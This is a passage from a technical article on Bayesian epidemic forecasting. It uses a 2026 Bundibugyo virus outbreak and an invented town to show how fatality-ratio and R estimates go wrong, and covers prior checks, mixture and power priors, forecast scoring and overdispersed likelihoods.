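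This update treats all 301 people who had not died as survivors, although many were still ill. Repeating it with later counts shows how large the error was. Each row of the table starts from CDC's original prior and uses cumulative counts, because updating one row's posterior with the next row's totals would count the same patients twice. The counts for 31 May and 13 June come from Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a page run by modellers at Northeastern University, and those for 24 June come from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. Later counts come from the growth-curve study, WHO and Global.health.

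| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Confirmed deaths | Crude CFR | Posterior mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | – | – | 33% (19.5% to 48.1%) |
| 31 May | 330 | 49 | 15% | 17% (13% to 21%) |
| 2 June | 363 | 62 | 17% | 19% (15% to 23%) |
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 23% | 24% (21% to 27%) |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 25% | 26% (23% to 28%) |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38% | 38% (36% to 40%) |
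| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 | 47% | 47% (45% to 48%) |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 48% | 48% (47% to 49%) |
| 14 November | 11,376 | 5,568 | 49% | 49% (48% to 50%) |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% | 49% (49% to 50%) |

The data first moved the estimate in the wrong direction and then well past the prior. The intervals were narrow throughout, and those for 2 June and 14 July do not overlap. The error came from the likelihood, which assumed that every outcome was already known. The prior hardly affected the result after a few hundred cases.

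The factor that McCabe and colleagues used to estimate cases from deaths can roughly correct for the delay. If cases double every 10 days, the factor is 2.07, so only about 175 of the 363 patients had been ill long enough to count. Replacing 363 with 175 gives a posterior mean of 35%, with an interval from 29% to 41%. The mean is 30% if cases double every 14 days and 43% if they double every 7 days. These intervals are still too narrow, but the correction removes the false impression that the virus had become milder. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, gave a similar warning in *Just how deadly is Ebola?* (2026) on 1 June, when early reports suggested a fatality rate of around 10%.

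Epiforecasts made a more complete correction by fitting cases, deaths and the delay between them together. On 13 June, when the crude CFR was 23%, it estimated the CFR at 28% to 61% (90% credible interval). This range is inconveniently wide for planning, but it includes both the 33% from earlier outbreaks and the 49% from later months. ECDC cautions that the results depended heavily on the model's inputs and assumptions because the data were limited.

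### What the ratio among confirmed cases leaves out

Delay explains only part of the low early ratio. If 49% of confirmed patients eventually die and cases double every 10 days, the formula gives a crude CFR of about 24%, but the actual figure on 31 May was 15%. Confirmation of deaths probably lagged too. In their June update, McCabe and colleagues noted that testing of suspected cases had expanded rapidly, while deaths were harder to assess afterwards. A patient who died before anyone took a sample could remain a suspected death indefinitely.

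Once most outcomes are known, the relationship is

crude CFR = true CFR × (share of deaths confirmed / share of cases confirmed).

The crude figure is biased if health workers miss deaths and cases at different rates. In May and June, the delay and the slow confirmation of deaths made it too low. By autumn, undetected mild cases may have made it too high.

The size of the overestimate depends on detection rates that nobody has measured well. Suppose health workers detect 35% of cases, the middle of Boum's range. If they detected every death, the true CFR would be only 17%. If they detected deaths at the same rate as other cases, it would be 49%. A CFR of 33%, as in the earlier outbreaks, would mean that they confirmed about half of all deaths, which is plausible in a region where many people die outside treatment centres. So the December counts do not show that the virus became deadlier than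 it was in 2007 and 2012, even though the Beta update gives an interval from 49% to 50%.

Reported recoveries are too incomplete to solve the problem. WHO's December report lists 3,512 recoveries, which leaves 2,829 confirmed patients with no recorded outcome. Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries gives 64%, but Global.health notes that Congo's official reports do not record recoveries consistently. With 450 to 500 new cases a week, probably well under a thousand of them were still early enough in their illness to die later. Most of the others had probably recovered without being counted.

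The 2007 outbreak had a smaller gap of the same kind. Its crude CFR was 34%, from 39 deaths among 116 confirmed and probable cases. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov assumed that officials had recorded every death but missed some patients who survived. They estimated that about 15% of cases had gone unrecorded, and put the CFR at 31% (22% to 43%) before control measures and 25% (16% to 35%) afterwards. Researchers who tested the blood of survivors' close contacts 29 months after the outbreak independently found 13 people who had been ill with the virus but did not appear in any count.

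## Detecting and correcting a wrong prior as data arrive

CDC's modellers could not tell from a single death count whether their prior for the R0 of Bundibugyo virus was too high. Forecasters often have more data than that. They can simulate epidemics from a prior before the counts arrive, compare the prior with the first weeks of data, and choose a form of prior that the data can easily override if it is wrong. This section illustrates most of these methods with the two priors from the opening example, EpiEstim's default (mean 5, standard deviation 5) and the informative prior from an earlier outbreak (mean 2.5, standard deviation 0.5).

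### Simulating epidemics from the prior

A prior predictive check needs no data beyond the epidemic's starting conditions. The forecaster draws a value of R from the prior, runs the model forward, and repeats this many times. If the simulated epidemics are absurd, the prior is wrong, whatever data arrive later.

EpiEstim's default prior gives a 14% probability that R is above 10. Starting from the invented town's 14 cases, an R of 10 would produce about 94,000 new cases a day within a week. That forecast is implausible, so the default is unsuitable for projecting cases without data, even though it does little harm when estimating R.

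The informative prior seems to pass a check for absurd curves. With R at 2.5, the town has about 120 new cases a day after a week, which is alarming but possible. However, this prior gives a probability of only 1 in 21,000 that R is below 1, so practically every simulated outbreak grows. A forecaster looking only for absurd curves would miss this, because each curve is believable on its own. The forecaster therefore also has to look for plausible outcomes that never appear in the simulations. In the Ebola forecasts for North Kivu, for instance, no simulation contained an outbreak in which control improved and then collapsed.

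The guide to EpiNow2 recommends prior predictive checks, but simulating whole epidemics from the package's priors requires extra code. The guide suggests plotting each prior first, which can reveal a prior that differs from its description. For example, the guide describes the default prior for R as having a median of 1 and a 95% range of 0.4 to 2.7. But a log-normal distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation of 1 has a median of 0.71 and a 95% range of 0.14 to 3.6, and it gives only a 34% probability that the outbreak is growing. Separate plots can't reveal problems caused by a combination of priors, such as the flat priors on two rates that together implied two-hour infections.

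### Refitting and testing for conflict

Once counts arrive, the forecaster can refit the model under a different prior. This shows how much a conclusion depends on the prior, but not which prior is better. EpiNow2's guide advises changing one prior at a time, so that any change in the results can be attributed to that prior. In the town, the two priors lead to opposite conclusions about growth after 3 cases and to the same conclusion after 300.

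The statistician George Box proposed a way to test the prior itself in 1980. The forecaster uses the prior predictive distribution to calculate how probable it was, in advance, that the data would be at least as surprising as the data that arrived. A very small probability indicates prior-data conflict. In the renewal model with a Gamma prior, the predicted count has

mean = (a/b) × L

variance = mean × (1 + L/b).

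With L = 40, the informative prior predicts 100 cases, with a standard deviation of 22. Under this prior, the probability of 30 cases or fewer is about 1 in 56,000, so such a low count clearly conflicts with it. Under the default prior, that probability is 14%. The default prior passes the test because it covers a very wide range of case counts, so passing is not evidence that a prior is useful.

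The test is weakest when cases are few, which is also when the prior most affects the estimate. After the town's first 3 cases, with L = 4, the informative prior had given a 2.3% probability to a count of 3 or fewer. That is suspicious, but not enough to abandon good evidence from an earlier outbreak, and the prior still keeps the estimate of R at 2.0. After 300 cases, the conflict between the prior and the data is overwhelming, but it hardly matters because the estimate has already fallen to 0.79.

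A small probability can also mean that the likelihood is wrong. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed separating this problem from a wrong prior by testing the prior only against a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. Suppose the 30 cases come from five districts, each with L = 8 and the same R. The total is sufficient for R, so counts of 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 give the same posterior as counts of 0, 1, 25, 3 and 1. But the uneven counts are practically impossible under a Poisson model with equal rates, whatever R is. The forecaster should first check how the cases are distributed across districts, because the total is a fair test of the prior only if the rest of the model is sound.

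### Cromwell's rule

No amount of evidence can correct a prior that gives the true value zero probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning zero probability only to logical impossibilities. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

Data can correct a prior that gives the true value of R a small probability, but not one that gives it zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks R is either 2 or 0.75 and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 2. If cases keep arriving at the town's ratio of 0.75 per unit of infectiousness, the odds will be even after about 20 cases.

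Forecasters have broken the rule mostly by treating assumptions as constants. Examples are the generation intervals fixed in January 2020 and the models that let R change only on lockdown dates. Software can make this easy to overlook. EpiNow2's default generation interval is exactly one day, and its guide tells users to replace it. If a user enters an uncertain interval instead, another default weights its prior by the length of the data series. The prior's influence then doesn't fade as the series grows, so more data will not correct a wrong interval.

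A wrong prior can still be slow to correct even if it gives every positive value of R some probability. The informative prior does this, yet after 30 cases its posterior mean is 1.10, well above the 0.75 estimated from the data alone. The likelihood is only 12 times higher at 0.75 than at 1.10, while the prior density is about 300 times higher at 1.10 than at 0.75. The posterior therefore centres on a compromise value that neither the old outbreak nor the new one supports.

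### Discounting the earlier outbreak

One remedy is to give old data less weight from the start. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the power prior for this purpose in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for R ∝ p(old data | R)^a₀ × initial prior for R.

An old case counts as much as a new one when a₀ = 1 and not at all when a₀ = 0. The informative prior in the example is EpiEstim's default prior updated at full weight with data from an earlier outbreak, which had 24 cases and L = 9.8. The table shows the effect of smaller weights.

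| Weight of the earlier outbreak, a₀ | Imaginary cases in the prior | Mean of R after 3 cases, L = 4 | Mean of R after 30 cases, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

CDC's prior for the fatality ratio of Bundibugyo virus worked in much the same way, with a weight of about a quarter on the two earlier outbreaks. The weight, a₀, is hard to choose. A forecaster can give it its own prior and estimate it, but one old outbreak and a few new cases provide little information about how similar the two outbreaks are. In practice, forecasters set a₀ mostly by judgement, and a fixed value discounts an earlier outbreak equally whether or not it resembles the current one.

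### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

A mixture prior lets the data decide how much to discount. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues developed a robust version in 2014 for clinical trials that borrow control patients from earlier trials. They built an informative prior from the earlier trials with a hierarchical model, then added a vague prior with a small weight in case the new trial was different. For the town, a forecaster might write

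prior = 90% × informative prior + 10% × EpiEstim default.

Bayes' rule updates each part separately with the Gamma-Poisson formula. It also updates the weights, making each part's new weight proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that part gave to the data. With L = 40, the vague default part gave exactly 30 cases a probability of 0.43%, and the informative part gave them about 6 in a million, a ratio of about 735 to 1 in favour of the vague part. Its prior odds were 1 to 9, so its posterior odds are about 82 to 1, a weight of 99%.

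| Data | Odds the data give in favour of the vague part | Weight of the vague part | Mean of R, mixture | Mean of R, informative prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 cases, L = 4 | 2.7 to 1 | 23% | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| 30 cases, L = 40 | 735 to 1 | 99% | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| 300 cases, L = 400 | 12,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.79 |

After 30 cases, the probability that the outbreak is growing is 74% under the informative prior alone and about 7% under the mixture. Using the mixture to protect against a wrong prior has very little downside if the informative prior is right. If there had been 100 cases, as the informative prior predicted, its weight in the mixture would have risen from 90% to 98%.

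The mixture can't help much in the first days. After 3 cases its mean is still 1.76, because so few data barely distinguish the two parts. The vague part works better if it covers only believable values of R, since making it vaguer slows the correction. If the forecaster gives it a mean and standard deviation of 50, one of the priors Cori and colleagues tried for Baltimore, its probability is spread so thinly over huge values of R that the first 3 cases favour the informative part by 3 to 1, even though they point to an R of 0.75. After 30 cases the vague part then has a weight of 90% instead of 99%.

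### Letting R drift

R also changes during an outbreak, so a prior that was right in the first week can be wrong in the sixth. Many models therefore use a prior on the whole path of R over time, usually on its logarithm so that R stays positive. The estimated path then adjusts to new data without the forecaster having to notice that the prior conflicts with them.

By default, EpiNow2 assumes that daily changes in log R follow a Gaussian process, meaning they are jointly normal and similar on nearby days. The prior for how long the changes stay similar has a median of about 20 days. The prior for their typical size puts 95% probability below 0.02, or about 2% a day.

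These defaults suit gradual change. In the European study of lockdowns, R fell from 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 1.75 on the log scale. With a typical daily change of 0.02 on that scale, a drop this large would take 44 days even if log R fell by twice the typical amount every day. Strong data can outweigh the prior, but data about the most recent days are always weak. For outbreaks with major interventions, the guide suggests allowing changes about five times as large.

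Sebastian and Minin (2025) compared six priors of this kind in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*. In a simple random walk, the expected log R is the same as the week before. A mean-reverting walk pulls log R towards 0, or R towards 1. A second-order random walk applies the random steps to the trend instead, so R tends to keep rising or falling. Integrated Brownian motion is the continuous-time version of the second-order walk. The other two priors were a Gaussian process on log R itself and EpiNow2's default.

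The differences affect forecasts because the prior determines how the model projects R beyond the last count. Suppose R was 1.5 two weeks ago and 1.2 last week. The central forecast of R for this week is 1.2 with a simple random walk, 0.96 with a second-order one, and 1.1 with a mean-reverting walk that halves log R each week. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a model that also pulls R towards 1, by using a Gaussian process with mean zero for log R. Pulling R towards 1 assumes that growth will slow, which is often true of a familiar winter virus but has less support for a new one.

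Sebastian and Minin simulated 100 outbreaks, each a year long, with a compartmental model and fitted renewal models to them, so the fitted models differed from the one that produced the data. They also refitted one of the outbreaks week by week, as a health office would, and kept only the latest estimate of R each time. The last column gives the number of weeks in which the 95% interval for R lay entirely on the correct side of 1.

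| Prior on R | Coverage of 95% intervals, whole curve | Average width | Coverage, latest week only | Average width | Weeks with the correct direction, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random walk | 99.4% | 0.45 | 97.7% | 0.57 | 34 |
| Mean-reverting walk | 99.3% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.55 | 36 |
| Second-order random walk | 95.3% | 0.25 | 95.5% | 0.58 | 36 |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 93.8% | 0.22 | 93.2% | 0.50 | 37 |
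| Gaussian process | 92.9% | 0.27 | 100% | 0.49 | 35 |
| EpiNow2 default | 97.1% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.72 | 32 |

In retrospective estimates for the whole year, the simple random walk gave intervals about twice as wide as necessary, and EpiNow2's default was among the most precise. For the latest week, however, EpiNow2's intervals were the widest. The weekly comparison comes from a single outbreak with no reporting delays, so a difference of a few weeks between priors is weak evidence. Still, a prior that works well in hindsight may not be the best one in real time.

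Sebastian and Minin then used COVID-19 cases from two Californian counties between June 2020 and February 2021. In Los Angeles, with 10 million residents, the choice of prior made little difference in real time. By late November, the intervals for R were above 1 under every prior except possibly EpiNow2's. In San Francisco, with 800,000 residents and far fewer cases, the smoother priors indicated growth quickly in December, except for EpiNow2's, whose intervals included 1 for longer. A new outbreak usually has even fewer cases than San Francisco did, so its estimates of R will depend more on the assumed drift.

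### Updating one day at a time

Refitting a complex model from the beginning every day can be slow. Sequential methods instead use yesterday's posterior as today's prior:

p(θ | counts up to today) ∝ p(today's count | earlier counts, θ) × p(θ | counts up to yesterday),

where θ stands for all the unknown parameters. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, do this in four steps:

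1. Draw 1,000 sets of parameters from the prior, and give each set 200 simulated epidemics.
2. Run every epidemic forward by a day.
3. Compare the predictions with the new count. Adjust the simulated epidemics towards it, and give more weight to parameter sets that predicted it well.
4. When too few sets hold most of the weight, drop the poor ones, copy the good ones and try new values near them.

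The fourth step adds new values, partly to avoid breaking Cromwell's rule by accident. A thousand draws give zero probability to every value not drawn, so without new values the method could never reach the true value if the original draws missed it.

Temfack and Wyse save time by approximating the probability of each count with a normal distribution, a technique from data assimilation in fields such as weather forecasting. In a simulated 60-day outbreak, this cut computing time from 38 minutes to 8, with errors of similar size. The credible intervals for the incubation and recovery rates narrowed steadily as counts arrived, but the intervals for R stayed wide, especially early on, because different combinations of rates fitted the counts equally well.

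If the calculation is exact, 60 daily updates give the same posterior as one fit to all 60 days, so updating daily doesn't by itself reduce the influence of a wrong prior any faster. It does give the forecaster a prediction for each count before it arrives, so they can see immediately when counts start to fall outside the expected range. Temfack and Wyse's simulations don't show how well the method recovers from a wrong prior, because their priors for the initial transmission rate were very narrow and centred on or close to the true value. They also fixed the reporting rate, because they could not separate it from transmission using the counts.

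### Scoring the forecasts

After a few weeks, a forecaster can score past forecasts against what happened. The simplest score is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) checks coverage for both 50% and 90% intervals, which is sensible because a forecast can be well calibrated for extreme outcomes but not for ordinary ones.

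Coverage alone is easy to satisfy. A forecaster who says "between zero and everyone" 19 times out of 20 and names an impossible number the other time has perfect 95% coverage. The interval score also takes account of width:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval,

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecast is 100 to 140 cases and another is 50 to 250. If 120 cases occur, the scores are 40 and 200, so the narrow forecast wins. If 150 occur, the narrow forecast misses by 10 and scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, while the wide one still scores 200. The weighted interval score combines several such intervals with the error of the median.

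The continuous ranked probability score uses the whole predictive distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, it equals

average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|.

Some scores are based on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which for a single-number forecast is the size of the error. Bosse (2024) points out that these scores neglect the exponential nature of epidemics, and suggests taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes first. A forecast of 100 cases when 200 occur is off by 100, and a forecast of 10,000 when 20,000 occur is off by 10,000, yet both are wrong by a factor of two. Without logarithms, the weeks around the peak dominate the average score. Logarithms are better for judging a prior, because its influence is greatest in the early weeks, when counts are small.

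Scores also need time to become informative. Ten weekly outcomes can reveal very poor forecasts but may not reveal moderate overconfidence. If a forecaster's 95% intervals are calibrated, all ten outcomes fall inside them 60% of the time. If the intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, this still happens 11% of the time.

Fixing an uncertain parameter at a single value can give forecast intervals very poor coverage. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) simulated epidemics in which one parameter determines how strongly the past affects current transmission. Early data could not determine this parameter, and forecasts that used a single fitted value were far too confident. With 80 days of data, about two weeks before the peak, averaging over the plausible values raised the coverage of 90% intervals for daily counts to 91%. With 60 days, averaging raised coverage to only 67%.

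*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson 2024) is the largest test in real conditions. It evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021 using many methods, not only Bayesian ones. Combined forecasts did better than other approaches, and most forecasts beat a naive baseline. But while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the observed number of cases less than half the time. The teams had months of data on the disease, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason. More likely, the forecasts gave too little probability to a sharp change in transmission.

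Good average coverage can hide errors in particular phases of an epidemic. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that forecasts were well calibrated overall, but that many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections in hospital, for example, they predicted a downturn in late January instead of mid-February. Forecasters should therefore score growth, peak and decline separately.

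### When the likelihood is wrong

A wider prior or a mixture can correct a mistaken belief about R, but not a mistaken model of how R produces the data. With enough cases, every reasonable prior leads to the same estimate, which can still be wrong if the likelihood is wrong.

A common example is the Poisson assumption that the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, as when a few people infect many others or laboratories report in batches. If the variance is four times the mean, the correct standard error is twice the Poisson one, and a nominal 95% interval for R contains the true value only about 67% of the time. With EpiEstim's default prior and 300 cases, the interval for the town's R runs from 0.67 to 0.84, and a vaguer prior would barely change it. If the variance is nine times the mean, the interval should be three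 times as wide, about 0.50 to 1.01.

*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* shows the problem in simulated outbreaks and recommends models that allow extra variation, such as the negative binomial. For German COVID-19 data, *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* found that this change considerably widened the intervals, which had been so narrow that they were hard to distinguish from the line showing the estimate. *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data* reports that allowing extra variation in either transmission or reporting was usually enough for reliable estimates of R0 and short-term forecasts. Cedar News' *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (2026) describes a comparison of Gaussian, Poisson and negative binomial models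 early in outbreaks, and its headline gives the same advice.

Extra variation doesn't help if the model has the wrong shape. *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves* compared three growth models. Two weeks ahead, their 95% intervals contained 86%, 64% and 14% of the outcomes. The 14% came from the logistic curve, which assumes a single symmetrical wave. In mpox outbreaks, people with the most partners tend to catch the infection early, so R falls faster than it would if everyone had similar numbers of contacts. In *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, Funk (2026) found that models that included this decline consistently produced better forecasts, in simulations and for five cities.

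Wide intervals can conceal a bad model. In a study of measles in Malawi, *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) found that standard Bayesian intervals contained more of the weekly counts than they should have. The paper attributes the excessive width to the model's inadequate structure, a problem that checking only for missed outcomes would not have revealed.

A wrong likelihood can also cause a forecaster to discard a good prior. Suppose the town's R really is 2.5, in line with the informative prior, and 100 people fall ill, but a laboratory backlog leaves only 30 of them in the count. The conflict test gives the same result, 1 in 56,000, and the mixture again moves 99% of its weight to the vague part. The forecaster announces an R of 0.78 while the outbreak is growing fast. The early fatality counts for Bundibugyo virus were similarly misleading because many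 patients' outcomes were still unknown. A conflict between prior and data is therefore a reason to check for reporting delays and changes in testing before discarding the prior.
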